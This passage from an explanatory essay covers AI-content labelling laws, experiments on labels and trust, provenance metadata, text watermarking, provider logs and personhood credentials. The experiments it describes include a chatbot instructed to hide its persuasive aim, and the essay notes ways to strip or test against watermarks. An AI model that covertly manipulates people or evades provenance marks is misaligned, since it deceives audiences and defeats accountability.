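Readers cannot see whether a review took place. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) describes a voluntary code whose signatories commit to policies for review and editorial responsibility, but dishonest publishers are unlikely to sign it. The French advertising agency that invented journalists for its 70 fake news sites could also have invented an editor for each. If the seller falsely claimed to have checked the lead figure but used the company's real name, the town would at least know who had lied to it, whereas a false name would leave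 the town with no label and no one to question.

### China, India and American states

Some places outside the EU, including China and California, also already require AI content to be marked or disclosed by law, according to *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026). The main rules differ in what they cover.

| Rule | In force since | Main disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | July 2019 | A bot used deceptively to sell something or influence a vote must declare itself |
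| Utah's AI disclosure law | May 2024 | Businesses must admit to using generative AI when a customer asks |
| China's labelling measures | September 2025 | AI services label text, images, audio and video, and users declare AI content when they post it |
| India's amended IT rules | February 2026 | Platforms label realistic synthetic audio and video, and large ones ask users to declare it |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | Systems identify themselves as AI, and deployers label deepfakes and unreviewed text on matters of public interest |
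| California's AI Transparency Act | August 2026 | Large AI companies offer users a visible label for images, audio and video |

India's labelling rules don't cover text, so the tap-water account's posts would need no label there. California's bot law was written for sellers like the one behind this account, but it defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or nearly all, automatic, so a seller who approved each draft could argue that the account was not a bot.

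China's labelling rules cover private users, whom the EU's rules leave out. An AI service in China may supply content without a visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the service keeps a record of the request for at least six months. Chinese platforms must also verify their users' real identities. The authorities could therefore probably trace someone who posts unlabelled AI content even though readers could not, which makes speakers more accountable to the state than to their audience.

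### Whether labels make messages less persuasive

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested the EU's notice for chatbots in an experiment with 1,500 British adults. In the last week of July 2026, participants talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot behaved the same way with everyone, but participants saw different information about it.

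| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's instructions, including its aim and the order to conceal it | 6.3 points |

The label made no meaningful difference, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Participants noticed the label, since 97.8% of those who saw only the label remembered it, but it gave them no new information. In all three groups, 98% or 99% of participants knew they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label remembered one anyway.

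Learning what the chatbot was for roughly halved its effect. Participants argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They did not leave early, but the experiment required at least two rounds of chat, and in real life they could have ignored the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed participants the chatbot's aim, its method and the instruction to conceal the aim all at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. An instruction to hide something is alarming in itself, and a campaign that only admitted to having a goal might lose less of its effect.

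This experiment is a poor guide to the tap-water account, whose readers don't know that a machine is writing. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment closer to that case, in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who received a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on their opinions, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

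The policy messages were arguments, however, and readers can judge an argument without trusting its author. Learning that an AI wrote the case for paying athletes doesn't make that case better or worse. But readers have only the speaker's word for a claim like "My daughter's blood test came back high", and an honest label would remove their reason to believe it. Experiments on persuasion have mostly used arguments, so they may understate how much labels affect testimony.

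Other results suggest modest effects. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate and reduced interest in the policy it discussed, but did not change support for the policy. The conflicting results on accuracy may come from wording, since "an expert AI model" is a flattering description. People also do not always understand what a label means. A label's wording, position and appearance all change how people interpret it, according to research by Gamage and colleagues cited in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*.

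### The penalty for honesty

A label that hardly changes how persuasive a message is can still reduce trust in the person who applies it. Schilke and Reimann (2025) studied how disclosing AI use affects trust in 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants. According to the summary in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), disclosure lowered trust because it made the work seem less legitimate, and did so even when participants already suspected AI involvement.

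The same review describes similar penalties for art and news. In a study with 565 participants, people liked identical paintings less and found them less meaningful when they thought AI had made them. In older research on news, readers preferred articles with a human byline to identical ones with a computer byline, although the computer-written articles had scored higher for credibility when readers did not know who wrote them.

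The penalty does not appear in every study. Li and Yang (2024) found that an AI label had no significant effect on trust, whether a person or a machine had written the text. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), which describes their result, showed readers AI-rewritten posts without a label and found no general loss of trust compared with human-written posts. More detailed instructions to the AI made the posts seem more trustworthy, but also easier to recognise as AI-written. A post could also gain credibility from material the AI had added, even though nobody had verified it.

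If this result and Schilke and Reimann's both hold more widely, readers mind being told that AI was used more than they mind the AI's writing. A job-seeker who polishes a LinkedIn post with AI might lose trust by mentioning it, and would not be worse off for keeping quiet.

Some of this penalty may be deserved, because readers are right to stop treating careful prose as a sign of effort when they learn that a machine wrote it. But participants also marked down paintings and articles identical to the ones they preferred, which is harder to justify.

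### What readers infer from a missing label

When only some disputed stories carry a warning, people find the stories without one more credible, even after researchers explain how the warnings work. Researchers found this "implied truth effect" with accuracy warnings, not AI labels, but Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI labels can also increase belief in unlabeled misleading AI content.

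When a platform labels only some deepfakes, viewers would be right to trust unlabelled content a little more. Suppose 30 of every 100 videos in a feed are deepfakes, and the platform labels 10 of those and nothing else. Of the 90 unlabelled videos, 20 are deepfakes, so the chance that an unlabelled video is fake falls from 30% to 22%. A viewer who treats every unlabelled video as real will still be wrong more than one time in five.

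If the platform labelled 27 of the 30 fakes, only 3 of the 73 unlabelled videos would be fake, or about 4%. Viewers would then have good reason to trust unlabelled videos more, so good labelling reduces the number of successful fakes but makes each one more valuable to the operator behind it.

### How much content carries a label

Platforms currently leave most deepfakes unlabelled. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube on subjects such as elections and public health, and had experts examine 500 of them. Only 33% of the deepfakes the experts identified carried a label from the platform. Those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

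The researchers also uploaded content from ten popular AI tools. The platforms labelled only 61% of these uploads, even though they still contained the standard hidden markings that identify AI content to software. The platforms may be improving, since in an earlier 2026 test by the publication Indicator, YouTube labelled about half of such uploads, TikTok a third and Instagram 14%. That test used fewer tools, so the figures are not directly comparable.

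Part of the explanation is legal. Under the AI Act, a platform that only hosts someone else's deepfake is not a deployer, so it has no duty to label it. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society and mentions labels as one way to do so, but does not make them compulsory.

American political campaigns often do not disclose their use of AI either. By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 campaign videos for the midterm elections that were made at least partly with AI. More than 70% of them did not disclose it, Fortune reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (October 2026).

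The figure does not show how many campaigns broke the law. Some used AI only in place of stock footage, and many state laws on election deepfakes apply only to deceptive depictions of candidates. Campaign advertisements also usually have to name whoever paid for them, so viewers may not know that AI made the video but can often find out who is responsible for it. A tap-water account with an honest AI notice is almost the reverse, because it discloses the AI but not the operator. Even so, if candidates with reputations to protect mostly do not disclose their use of AI, anonymous operators are unlikely to volunteer it.

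### Why the deceptive stay silent

Disclosure rules can give speakers a reason to deceive. An honest speaker who applies the label may lose some trust, which a deceptive speaker avoids by leaving it off, unless somebody finds out. The deceptive speaker may even benefit from the implied truth effect. Rijsbosch and colleagues also mention studies in which labelled content attracted less engagement, which gives people who earn money from views another reason not to disclose.

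Fines are supposed to correct this, but their effect depends on how likely the seller is to be caught. For small businesses, the EU's maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower. If the bottled-water seller turns over €400,000 a year, the largest possible fine is €12,000. With a 1% chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most €120. If an honest label would cost more than that in lost sales, a seller who cares only about money will leave it off. A 20% chance would raise the expected fine to as much as €2,400, but someone would have to connect the account to the seller.

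Another reply is to take the decision about whether to disclose away from the speaker. The EU does this by requiring providers to build the notice into their chatbots, and platforms do it by applying labels automatically. This should work well against people who are careless or embarrassed, but it does little to stop a seller who runs a downloaded model and removes any notice that came with it.

The penalty might also fade once disclosure becomes normal. In Jakesch and colleagues' Airbnb experiment, participants distrusted AI-written profiles only when they thought that other hosts had written their own. Before disclosure becomes normal, though, there will be a long period in which only some people disclose, and those who do can expect the largest penalty then.

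Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose that campaigns disclose a chatbot's purpose as well as the fact that it is an AI. This would give audiences more useful information but worsen the incentive problem. Participants who learned the chatbot's instructions thought less of the campaign's methods and supported tougher penalties for the campaign, so no campaign would volunteer the information. A dishonest campaign could also publish harmless instructions and give the chatbot different ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

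Lawmakers can also exempt honest speakers from labels that give readers little information. If a water company's AI system drafts a true warning about lead, an AI label might lead some parents to ignore it. Under the EU's editorial exemption, the company can omit the label if an engineer checks the warning and the company publishes it under its own name. The bottled-water seller could use the same exemption, but only if it checked the facts and took responsibility for its posts.

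## Records of where content came from

A seller who leaves the AI label off a post may have used software that marks its output anyway. Such a mark is a provenance record, meaning information attached to or embedded in content about how or when it was made, or who made it. Readers usually need software to see one. A provenance record can reveal AI use even when the seller is unwilling to disclose it, but only if the seller chose a tool that adds one and somebody checks for it.

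### How a signed record works

The main standard for images and other files comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Its records are known as Content Credentials. Suppose a resident photographs a laboratory report on her tap water, using a phone that supports the standard. In outline, C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification works like this:

1. The phone's camera program writes statements about the photograph, such as when it took the picture and on what model of phone. C2PA calls these "assertions".
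2. The program computes a hash of the image, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file's data. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build another image with the same one.
3. The program combines the hashes of the image and the assertions into a "claim", and signs the claim with a secret key. A certificate links this key to a name, perhaps the phone's manufacturer.
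4. The assertions, claim and signature together form a "manifest", which normally travels inside the image file.
5. A neighbour's software later checks the signature and the certificate, computes the hashes again, and compares them with the signed ones.

If the resident crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, that program adds a second signed manifest describing the crop and keeps the first one as history. The neighbour's software can then check both. If the resident uses a program that doesn't support the standard, the old hash will no longer match the picture, or the record may disappear.

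Anyone can make a key and sign something with it, so the software also has to decide which signers to trust. C2PA (2025) describes one list of trusted signers and another of trusted services that certify the time of a signature. Certificates expire, but a trusted time-stamp lets software confirm years later that the certificate was valid when the phone signed the picture.

### What a valid signature proves

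A valid signature proves that whoever controls the key signed this record and that nobody has changed the signed content since, but not that the content is true. If the bottled-water seller forged a laboratory report, printed it and photographed it, every check would succeed, because the phone did photograph that paper. C2PA says that Content Credentials do not show whether the recorded information is "true".

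The signature also doesn't prove that the signer is the author, because the signer is often the company behind a tool. When ChatGPT makes a picture of brown water, OpenAI signs the record. Neighbours who check it learn that the picture came from OpenAI's software, but not who asked for it.

*Identity Assertion*, a companion specification, describes the additional signed statement needed to name a person or organisation. The named party uses its own credential to sign hashes of particular assertions in the record. A newspaper could do this to endorse a photograph, and could not easily deny the endorsement later. This is much closer to accountability than a tool's signature, but it shows only that the newspaper endorsed the photograph, and the newspaper may have been fooled.

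Detailed records can also expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) discusses whether marking rules written for AI could reveal the identity of a hypothetical filmmaker who anonymously sends reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing.

### Counting favoured words

Signed metadata is little use for a message board post, because the metadata stays in the original file when someone copies a paragraph out of it. Developers can instead hide a mark in a model's choice of words.

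A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and picks each one from a list of candidates with different probabilities. In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed using a secret key and the preceding text to make a new, random-looking split of the vocabulary into "green" and "red" lists before each choice. The model then gives green tokens a small bonus, so it picks them more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens.

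The detector then calculates

z = (G - γT) / √(Tγ(1 - γ)).

T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green ones, and γ (gamma) is the fraction of the vocabulary on the green list. Without a watermark, about γT tokens would be green by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how far that chance count typically falls from γT, so z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds γT.

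Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green at each step, and the detector finds 130 green tokens. We would expect about 100 by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.07, so z = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.24. A text written without the key would score this high about once in 90,000 times.

The test is much weaker on short texts. A 40-token warning about lead with the same proportion of green tokens would have 26, instead of the expected 20. Its z would be only about 1.9, and a score at least that high occurs by chance about once in 35 times. A moderator who tested every short post on the board at that threshold would soon accuse many innocent people.

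### How current watermarks choose words

The bonus in Kirchenbauer's watermark slightly changes a model's word probabilities. The watermarking systems that large developers now use mostly avoid this by changing only how words are randomly drawn from those probabilities.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could be "overcast" or "grey", and an ordinary model uses a random number to choose between them. With the watermark, the choice depends instead on the key and the previous few words. This favours "overcast" in some sentences and "grey" in others, so neither word becomes more common overall. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of dice. The moves look random to the players, but someone who knows where in pi the game started can recognise the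 sequence.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The model draws several candidate tokens according to its usual probabilities, and the key determines a series of random-looking scores for each one. The candidates then compete in a knockout tournament, with a different score deciding each round, and the winner goes into the text. A detector with the key recalculates the scores and tests whether the chosen tokens scored higher than chance would explain, which is the same basic idea as counting green words.

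The watermark's key can determine the next word only where more than one word would fit. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the model has to write "Mathematica", so the key cannot affect the choice. A bare list of lead readings would be hard to watermark for the same reason.

OpenAI watermarks text with its own method, textGrain. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports the company's test results. When the detector was set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, it found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. The rates were substantially lower for mathematics, where wording can vary less. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

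Any kind of mark can be lost when people edit, convert or copy content, and can also end up on content that somebody else created. OpenAI therefore combines signed metadata with an invisible watermark in the pixels for images. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the metadata can carry more detail, while the watermark is more likely to survive something like a screenshot.

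### Logs kept by AI providers

A company that runs a model on its own servers can also log which account made each request, when, and what the model wrote. If the seller used such a service, the log might contain the instruction to frighten parents and the name on the credit card used to pay for the service. A watermark or a tool's signature wouldn't reveal either one.

| | Signed metadata | Text watermark | Provider's log |
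|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | The signer, the tool and later edits | A sign that a particular company's model chose many of the words | Typically the account, time, request and output |
| Who can check it | Anyone with suitable software | Mostly the provider and organisations it approves | The provider, and authorities that can compel it to search |
| Whether it identifies the operator | Only if the operator signs it or the record names them | No | Often, if the account details are genuine |

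Anthropic and OpenAI designed their text watermarks so that detecting one does not reveal the user or the conversation. This protects people who ask chatbots about their health or their marriages, but it also means the town could establish that Claude wrote the tap-water post without learning who was responsible for it.

The town could use the watermark and the log together. It does not know which of dozens of AI companies to ask, and a watermark would narrow this down to one. If a court then ordered that company to search its log for the post, the company might find the seller's account. This would only work if the company had kept the log and the post still resembled what the model wrote. If the seller had run a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer would have no log to search.

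One drawback of logs is that the company must store what many honest people asked in order to trace one dishonest seller. China's record-keeping rule is narrower, since it covers only requests for content without a visible label.

### How many generators mark their output

In early 2025, many AI image systems did not mark their output. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) examined 50 such systems and found that only 19 (38%) used a machine-readable mark. Twelve put the mark in metadata, which is easily lost, and eight used invisible watermarks, so at least one did both. Only nine (18%) placed a visible mark or notice in the image.

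Counting by system probably understates coverage, because a few popular systems make a large share of all images. *SynthID-Image* (2025) reports that Google was already watermarking all its AI-generated images.

Text watermarking was further behind. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (November 2025) found that Google marked text but OpenAI did not, and it found no text watermark at Anthropic. OpenAI had held back partly because it worried that watermarking could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language.

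All three companies now mark at least some text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models with text watermarks, including its newest, although six older ones may not carry the mark reliably under some settings. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU. Businesses that use OpenAI's models through its developer interface get no watermark unless they ask for one. An operator who runs many accounts would probably use that interface, so the operator often decides whether the text carries a mark.

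A mark also helps readers only if a platform keeps it and displays it. In the 2026 upload test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, platforms labelled only 61% of the AI content they received, although its hidden markings were intact. If 38% of AI images carried a mark and platforms labelled 61% of those, viewers would see a label on about 23% of AI images. This is only a rough illustration, because the 38% and 61% figures come from different tests.

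### What a missing mark means

A clean result from a watermark detector is usually weak evidence that a human wrote something, though many people will treat it as proof. Suppose a message board has 1,000 long posts, half of them written by AI, and 40% of the AI posts carry a watermark. A detector finds 80% of those watermarks and wrongly flags 1% of the other posts.

The detector would find no mark in 495 of the human posts and 337 of the AI posts, so a clean result would raise the chance that a human wrote a post from 50% to only about 59%. If every AI post carried a watermark, a clean result would raise it to about 83%. But these averages do not apply to a seller who deliberately uses a model without a watermark, because that seller's posts would almost always look clean.

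If OpenAI's public checker for images and audio finds no mark on an image, it rightly does not report that the image came from somewhere else.

Finding a mark is much stronger evidence. In the same example, 163 of the 168 flagged posts would be AI-written. As with other detectors, that share would fall sharply if few of the posts came from AI.

Even a correctly detected watermark shows only that a model probably worked on the text at some point. Claude chooses every word when it translates a text, so the translation carries a watermark. If a resident used Claude to translate her own warning about lead from Vietnamese, a detector would flag her post but not the seller's invented warning, which was written with an unmarked model.

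Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that the watermark can flag text that Claude only proofread, which the law exempts from marking. Anthropic replies that a few corrections usually leave too little of a pattern to detect. Both can be right, because rewriting every second sentence might leave a detectable pattern even though changing one comma does not. But someone who sees only the finished text cannot tell how much Claude changed.

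### Marking rules in the EU and California

Much of the recent growth in marking comes from the EU. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that machines can identify them as AI-generated. This requirement is separate from the duty to show people a label, and it applies to the provider whether or not the user wants to disclose anything.

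The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and now applies to older ones too. Providers of systems already on the EU market had until 2 December to comply, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, traces this four-month transition to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus.

The law does not specify a technique, but a voluntary code does. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June. A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), describes a layered approach that combines signed metadata with other marks. According to Anthropic, around 190 companies and organisations have signed the code. In return, the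 Commission promises in *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* that enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow the code.

The code makes allowances for short texts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. She said the drafters discussed a threshold with major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. The tap-water warning would probably be shorter than that, as would much of what people post about their neighbours, their water or their politicians.

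The resident could not check a longer post either. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their text detectors to approved organisations, which in Anthropic's case include regulators, police, media, fact-checkers and researchers. A local newspaper might get access and check posts for the town. Scott Aaronson, who proposed an early watermark for language models while working at OpenAI, said he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*).

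Opening the detectors to everyone carries risks. OpenAI cites missed watermarks and false positives, and a parent accused of being a bot would have trouble disproving it. A public detector would also let dishonest operators test their posts before publishing them. But while the detectors stay closed, readers have to rely on an intermediary for a check that the law introduced partly for their benefit.

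California's AI Transparency Act takes nearly the opposite approach. Since 2 August 2026, it has required AI providers with more than a million monthly users to offer the public a free detection tool, which must not reveal personal information that it finds in the content. It also requires a hidden mark that gives the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The Act covers images, video and audio but leaves out text, so it would help the resident with a fake photograph of brown water but not with the warning itself.

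A 2025 amendment extends the Californian rules to three more groups. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance information that content carries and must not knowingly remove it. From the same date, websites that host AI systems for download must not knowingly offer systems that leave out the required marks. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must offer signed or similarly marked pictures on new devices. The platform rule deals with the weakness that Rijsbosch and colleagues measured, in which a mark reaches the platform but not the viewer.

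### Showing readers the evidence for a claim

All these records concern where content came from, but readers mostly want to know whether it is true. A label that says only that AI was used can make them distrust true texts as well as false ones. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, tested whether showing the sources behind a text works better.

The 81 participants each read three short summaries, about silk, matcha and quantum computing, and rated how factual each was from 0 to 10. Some summaries were accurate, and others were polished but false, with invented details such as a silk-making emperor of a "Hua Dynasty" that never existed. Each participant saw one summary with no notice, one with a banner labeling it as made with AI, and one with a panel that counted verified claims and listed sources.

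| What accompanied the text | Average rating of true text | Average rating of false text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.78 | 6.28 | -0.50 |
| AI banner | 6.70 | 5.04 | 1.66 |
| Panel of verified claims and sources | 8.08 | 3.93 | 4.15 |

Without help, participants could not tell true text from invented text. The panel helped them considerably. True text scored higher with the panel than with the banner, and higher with the banner than with nothing. In this experiment, then, the label caused no loss of trust in true text for the panel to repair, although Zhang and colleagues describe the result as reversing the "transparency penalty". The study does support showing sources over a bare label.

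The panel was also always right, because the researchers decided in advance what it would show. They tested a real version separately on 200 AI-written answers. Given a random pair of one true and one false answer, it would score the true one higher about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Counting supporting sources alone did no better than chance, partly because popular misconceptions also have plenty of sources. Readers who trusted the real version as much as these participants trusted the panel would often be misled. The result for false text with the panel is also less certain, because it came only from the summary about matcha.

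A panel like this would work well for the question of whether boiling removes lead, because many reliable websites cover it. It would help much less with the mother's report of her daughter's blood test, because no website can confirm what happened in her family. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that new information and oral histories may look unverified only because nobody has published them. The panel could show no verified claims for the mother's post even if the post were true, and her neighbours would still have to decide whether to believe her.

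## Credentials for people and AI agents, and the case for anonymity

The mother whose daughter has lead in her blood would be easier to believe if she could prove that she is a real person with only one account on the message board. Giving her name might prove this, but it would also tie her name to her daughter's medical history. In 2001, Friedman and Resnick described a certificate that would let her prove this while staying anonymous.

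### One lasting pseudonym per community

Friedman and Resnick propose that an intermediary give each person at most one "once-in-a-lifetime identifier" for each community, or "arena". The holder cannot replace this pseudonym, and nobody can connect it to a legal name. People could still post under ordinary usernames, but readers would wonder why they had not committed to a lasting identifier.

An intermediary that kept a list of everyone's pseudonyms could leak it or hand it to the police. A technique called a blind signature makes the list unnecessary. Friedman and Resnick explain it with an envelope and carbon paper:

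1. The mother writes a pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name.
2. The intermediary checks her signature and makes sure that she has not already asked for an identifier in this arena.
3. It signs the outside of the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter.
4. She takes out the letter, which now certifies a pseudonym that the intermediary has never seen.

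Software does this with arithmetic. In one common method, RSA, the intermediary publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. To sign a number m, it computes m^d and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e, which gives back m. To hide m, the mother picks a random number r and sends m × r^e. Signing this produces m^d × r, which she divides by r to get a valid signature on m.

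With toy values of n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, suppose her pseudonym is 5 and she picks r = 2. She computes 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 7. The intermediary computes 7⁷, which leaves a remainder of 28, and she divides that by 2 to get 14. Anyone can confirm that 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5, her pseudonym. The intermediary saw only the 7, which could have come from almost any other pseudonym. Real keys are hundreds of digits long.

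The intermediary could still guess from timing who is behind a pseudonym. If the mother is the only person to request an identifier on Tuesday, and one new pseudonym appears that evening, it is probably hers. Friedman and Resnick suggest waiting for a random period before using a new identifier.

These certificates raise c, the cost of a new name that readers will believe. The bottled-water seller can still open as many ordinary accounts as before, but can replace a certified name only by borrowing someone else's identity. In Friedman and Resnick's game, this restores almost full cooperation without mistreating newcomers, because a certified newcomer cannot be a cheat returning under a new name. The engineer who joins the board to post one true warning would benefit most.

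The seller can still lie once before losing the certified name, which may be enough for someone with a single warehouse to empty. If the arena covered only this town's board, the seller could tell the same lie once in each of forty towns. A wider arena makes a bad record count against people in more places, but it also connects activities that they want to keep apart. Friedman and Resnick mention a seller of sex toys who would rather sell children's toys under another name.

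### Personhood credentials

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, adapt this idea to an internet full of capable AI systems. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a person who has not already received one from the same issuer. To enrol, people must do something that AI cannot, such as appear in person or show a document that they had to appear in person to get. A state could, for example, offer a credential to everyone with a tax number.

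The holder can then use the credential on many websites without enrolling again. Her phone gives each website a different pseudonym for her and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she has a valid credential without revealing which one. The message board could recognise the mother when she returned and refuse her a second account. But if the board, a hospital's website and the issuer compared their records, the credential would not help them discover that they had dealt with the same woman, though cookies and other tracking might.

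Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single institution decides who counts as a person. But each person could then get one credential from every issuer. If the board accepted five issuers and allowed one account per credential, the seller could pose as at most five worried parents, not two hundred.

A personhood credential would not show that the mother lives in the town or has a daughter. Someone on another continent could hold an equally valid one. The board could also ask for proof of a local address, which Adler and colleagues say people could combine with the credential. But each extra proof narrows down who she might be.

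### What people were using by late 2026

World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, runs the best-known scheme. People enrol by letting a device called an orb scan their irises. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) gives World's own count of 17.9 million sign-ups in April, including about 1.1 million in North America. If these were spread evenly over the populations of the United States and Canada, a message board with 400 members would have about one enrolled member.

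Counts of World IDs can include people who have never had their eyes scanned. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* reports that only 12.35 million of an earlier total of 26.1 million World IDs belonged to people who had visited an orb. World also offers weaker checks based on a selfie or a government document, and each company that uses the system decides which level to require. A "verified human" may therefore have only taken a selfie, and Adler and colleagues say AI is increasingly able to pass selfie checks.

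Zoom and financial firms including Bain Capital and VanEck adopted World's technology in October 2026, according to *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026). Zoom shows a blue badge beside participants who have passed a check in which an app compares an image from their phone's camera with the encrypted record from the orb. The badge also signals that participants are who they claim to be. That is useful to a bank worried about deepfakes, but it goes beyond proving that someone is a person and would be no use to someone who wants to stay anonymous.

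The European Union is basing its credentials on state documents. According to Porcelli's *Clear Human Web* (2026), every member state is due to offer residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026, containing a credential unique to each person. Websites would have to register with the authorities to query the wallet directly, and they could link a person's visits if they saw the same credential twice.

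Porcelli proposes that one registered issuer check the wallet and give its owner a limited number of blind-signed tokens. The owner's browser would use one token to start a session on a website. This would reveal to the website only that a person had vouched for the visitor. Cloudflare and Apple already use tokens of this type, but theirs show that a device is genuine or that someone has solved a puzzle. People could currently get around Porcelli's limit, because the wallet design lets them create several pseudonyms with the same issuer and collect a full set of tokens under each one.

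### Renting a human

All these schemes show that a human enrolled, but that person can then lend, sell or automate the account. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people would verify accounts and hand them over to AI systems.

Something similar happened at Idena, a blockchain project that paid verified humans. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) covers the project from its launch in August 2019 to May 2022. Every one to three weeks, all participants had the same two minutes to solve six picture puzzles, so even the fastest could maintain only two or three accounts. Bots did not pass the test in this period, though today's AI systems might. Idena's problems came from people.

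"Puppeteers" recruited participants to take the test and then controlled their accounts, sometimes paying them a share of the rewards. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least 40% of the accounts and received about 48% of the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts. The rewards were only $2 to $14 for half an hour's work. These findings come from one of Idena's own founders, Nikulin.

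To discourage people from selling their accounts, Idena locked 20% of each account's earnings. Withdrawing this money destroyed the account's verified status, so a buyer risked paying for an account that the seller could immediately empty and ruin. This deterred one-off sales but not puppeteers, who had a continuing arrangement with the participants and could pay them again after the next test.

Idena's rewards gave people a reason to collect accounts. A credential without payments would attract fewer people trying to control many accounts, but it would still become valuable once readers believed those who held it. The Block's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023) covers a Chinese report that World credentials were on sale for as little as $30. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* adds that the report did not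 establish whether the iris scans for sale were genuine. World denied having a problem with black-market scans but said it had detected several hundred cases of fraud.

A $30 credential is a better defence against crowds of fake people than against one determined liar. Two hundred fake residents would cost the seller $6,000, which might be more than the lie is worth, but one replacement account would cost only $30. If a lie brings in $1,000 and has a 50% chance of discovery, a new name would have to cost $2,000 for the lie to stop being profitable on average.

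Issuers could make credentials expire or ask holders to verify themselves again, and World's camera check would detect a borrower whose face doesn't match the holder's. These measures make lending credentials less convenient but don't stop it, since Idena's participants came back every few weeks to take the test for the puppeteers who controlled their accounts.

The seller can also enrol honestly and have an AI system write every post. Porcelli accepts this, because people may want assistants to browse and post for them, and concedes that no website could tell such an assistant from a rented credential. Sellers who automate their own accounts are still easier to hold accountable than those who rent, because they risk losing the only account they can get rather than somebody else's.

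### Identifiers for AI agents

Another approach is to give the AI agent its own credential. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying each "instance", roughly one user's session with a system. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently if one user asks for recipes and the other asks for help with scams.

The ID would combine a unique string of characters with information about the instance, such as technical documentation, safety certificates, past incidents, and links to any instances that it created or that created it. The company that runs the model for its users would issue and sign the ID, so that it would be hard to forge.

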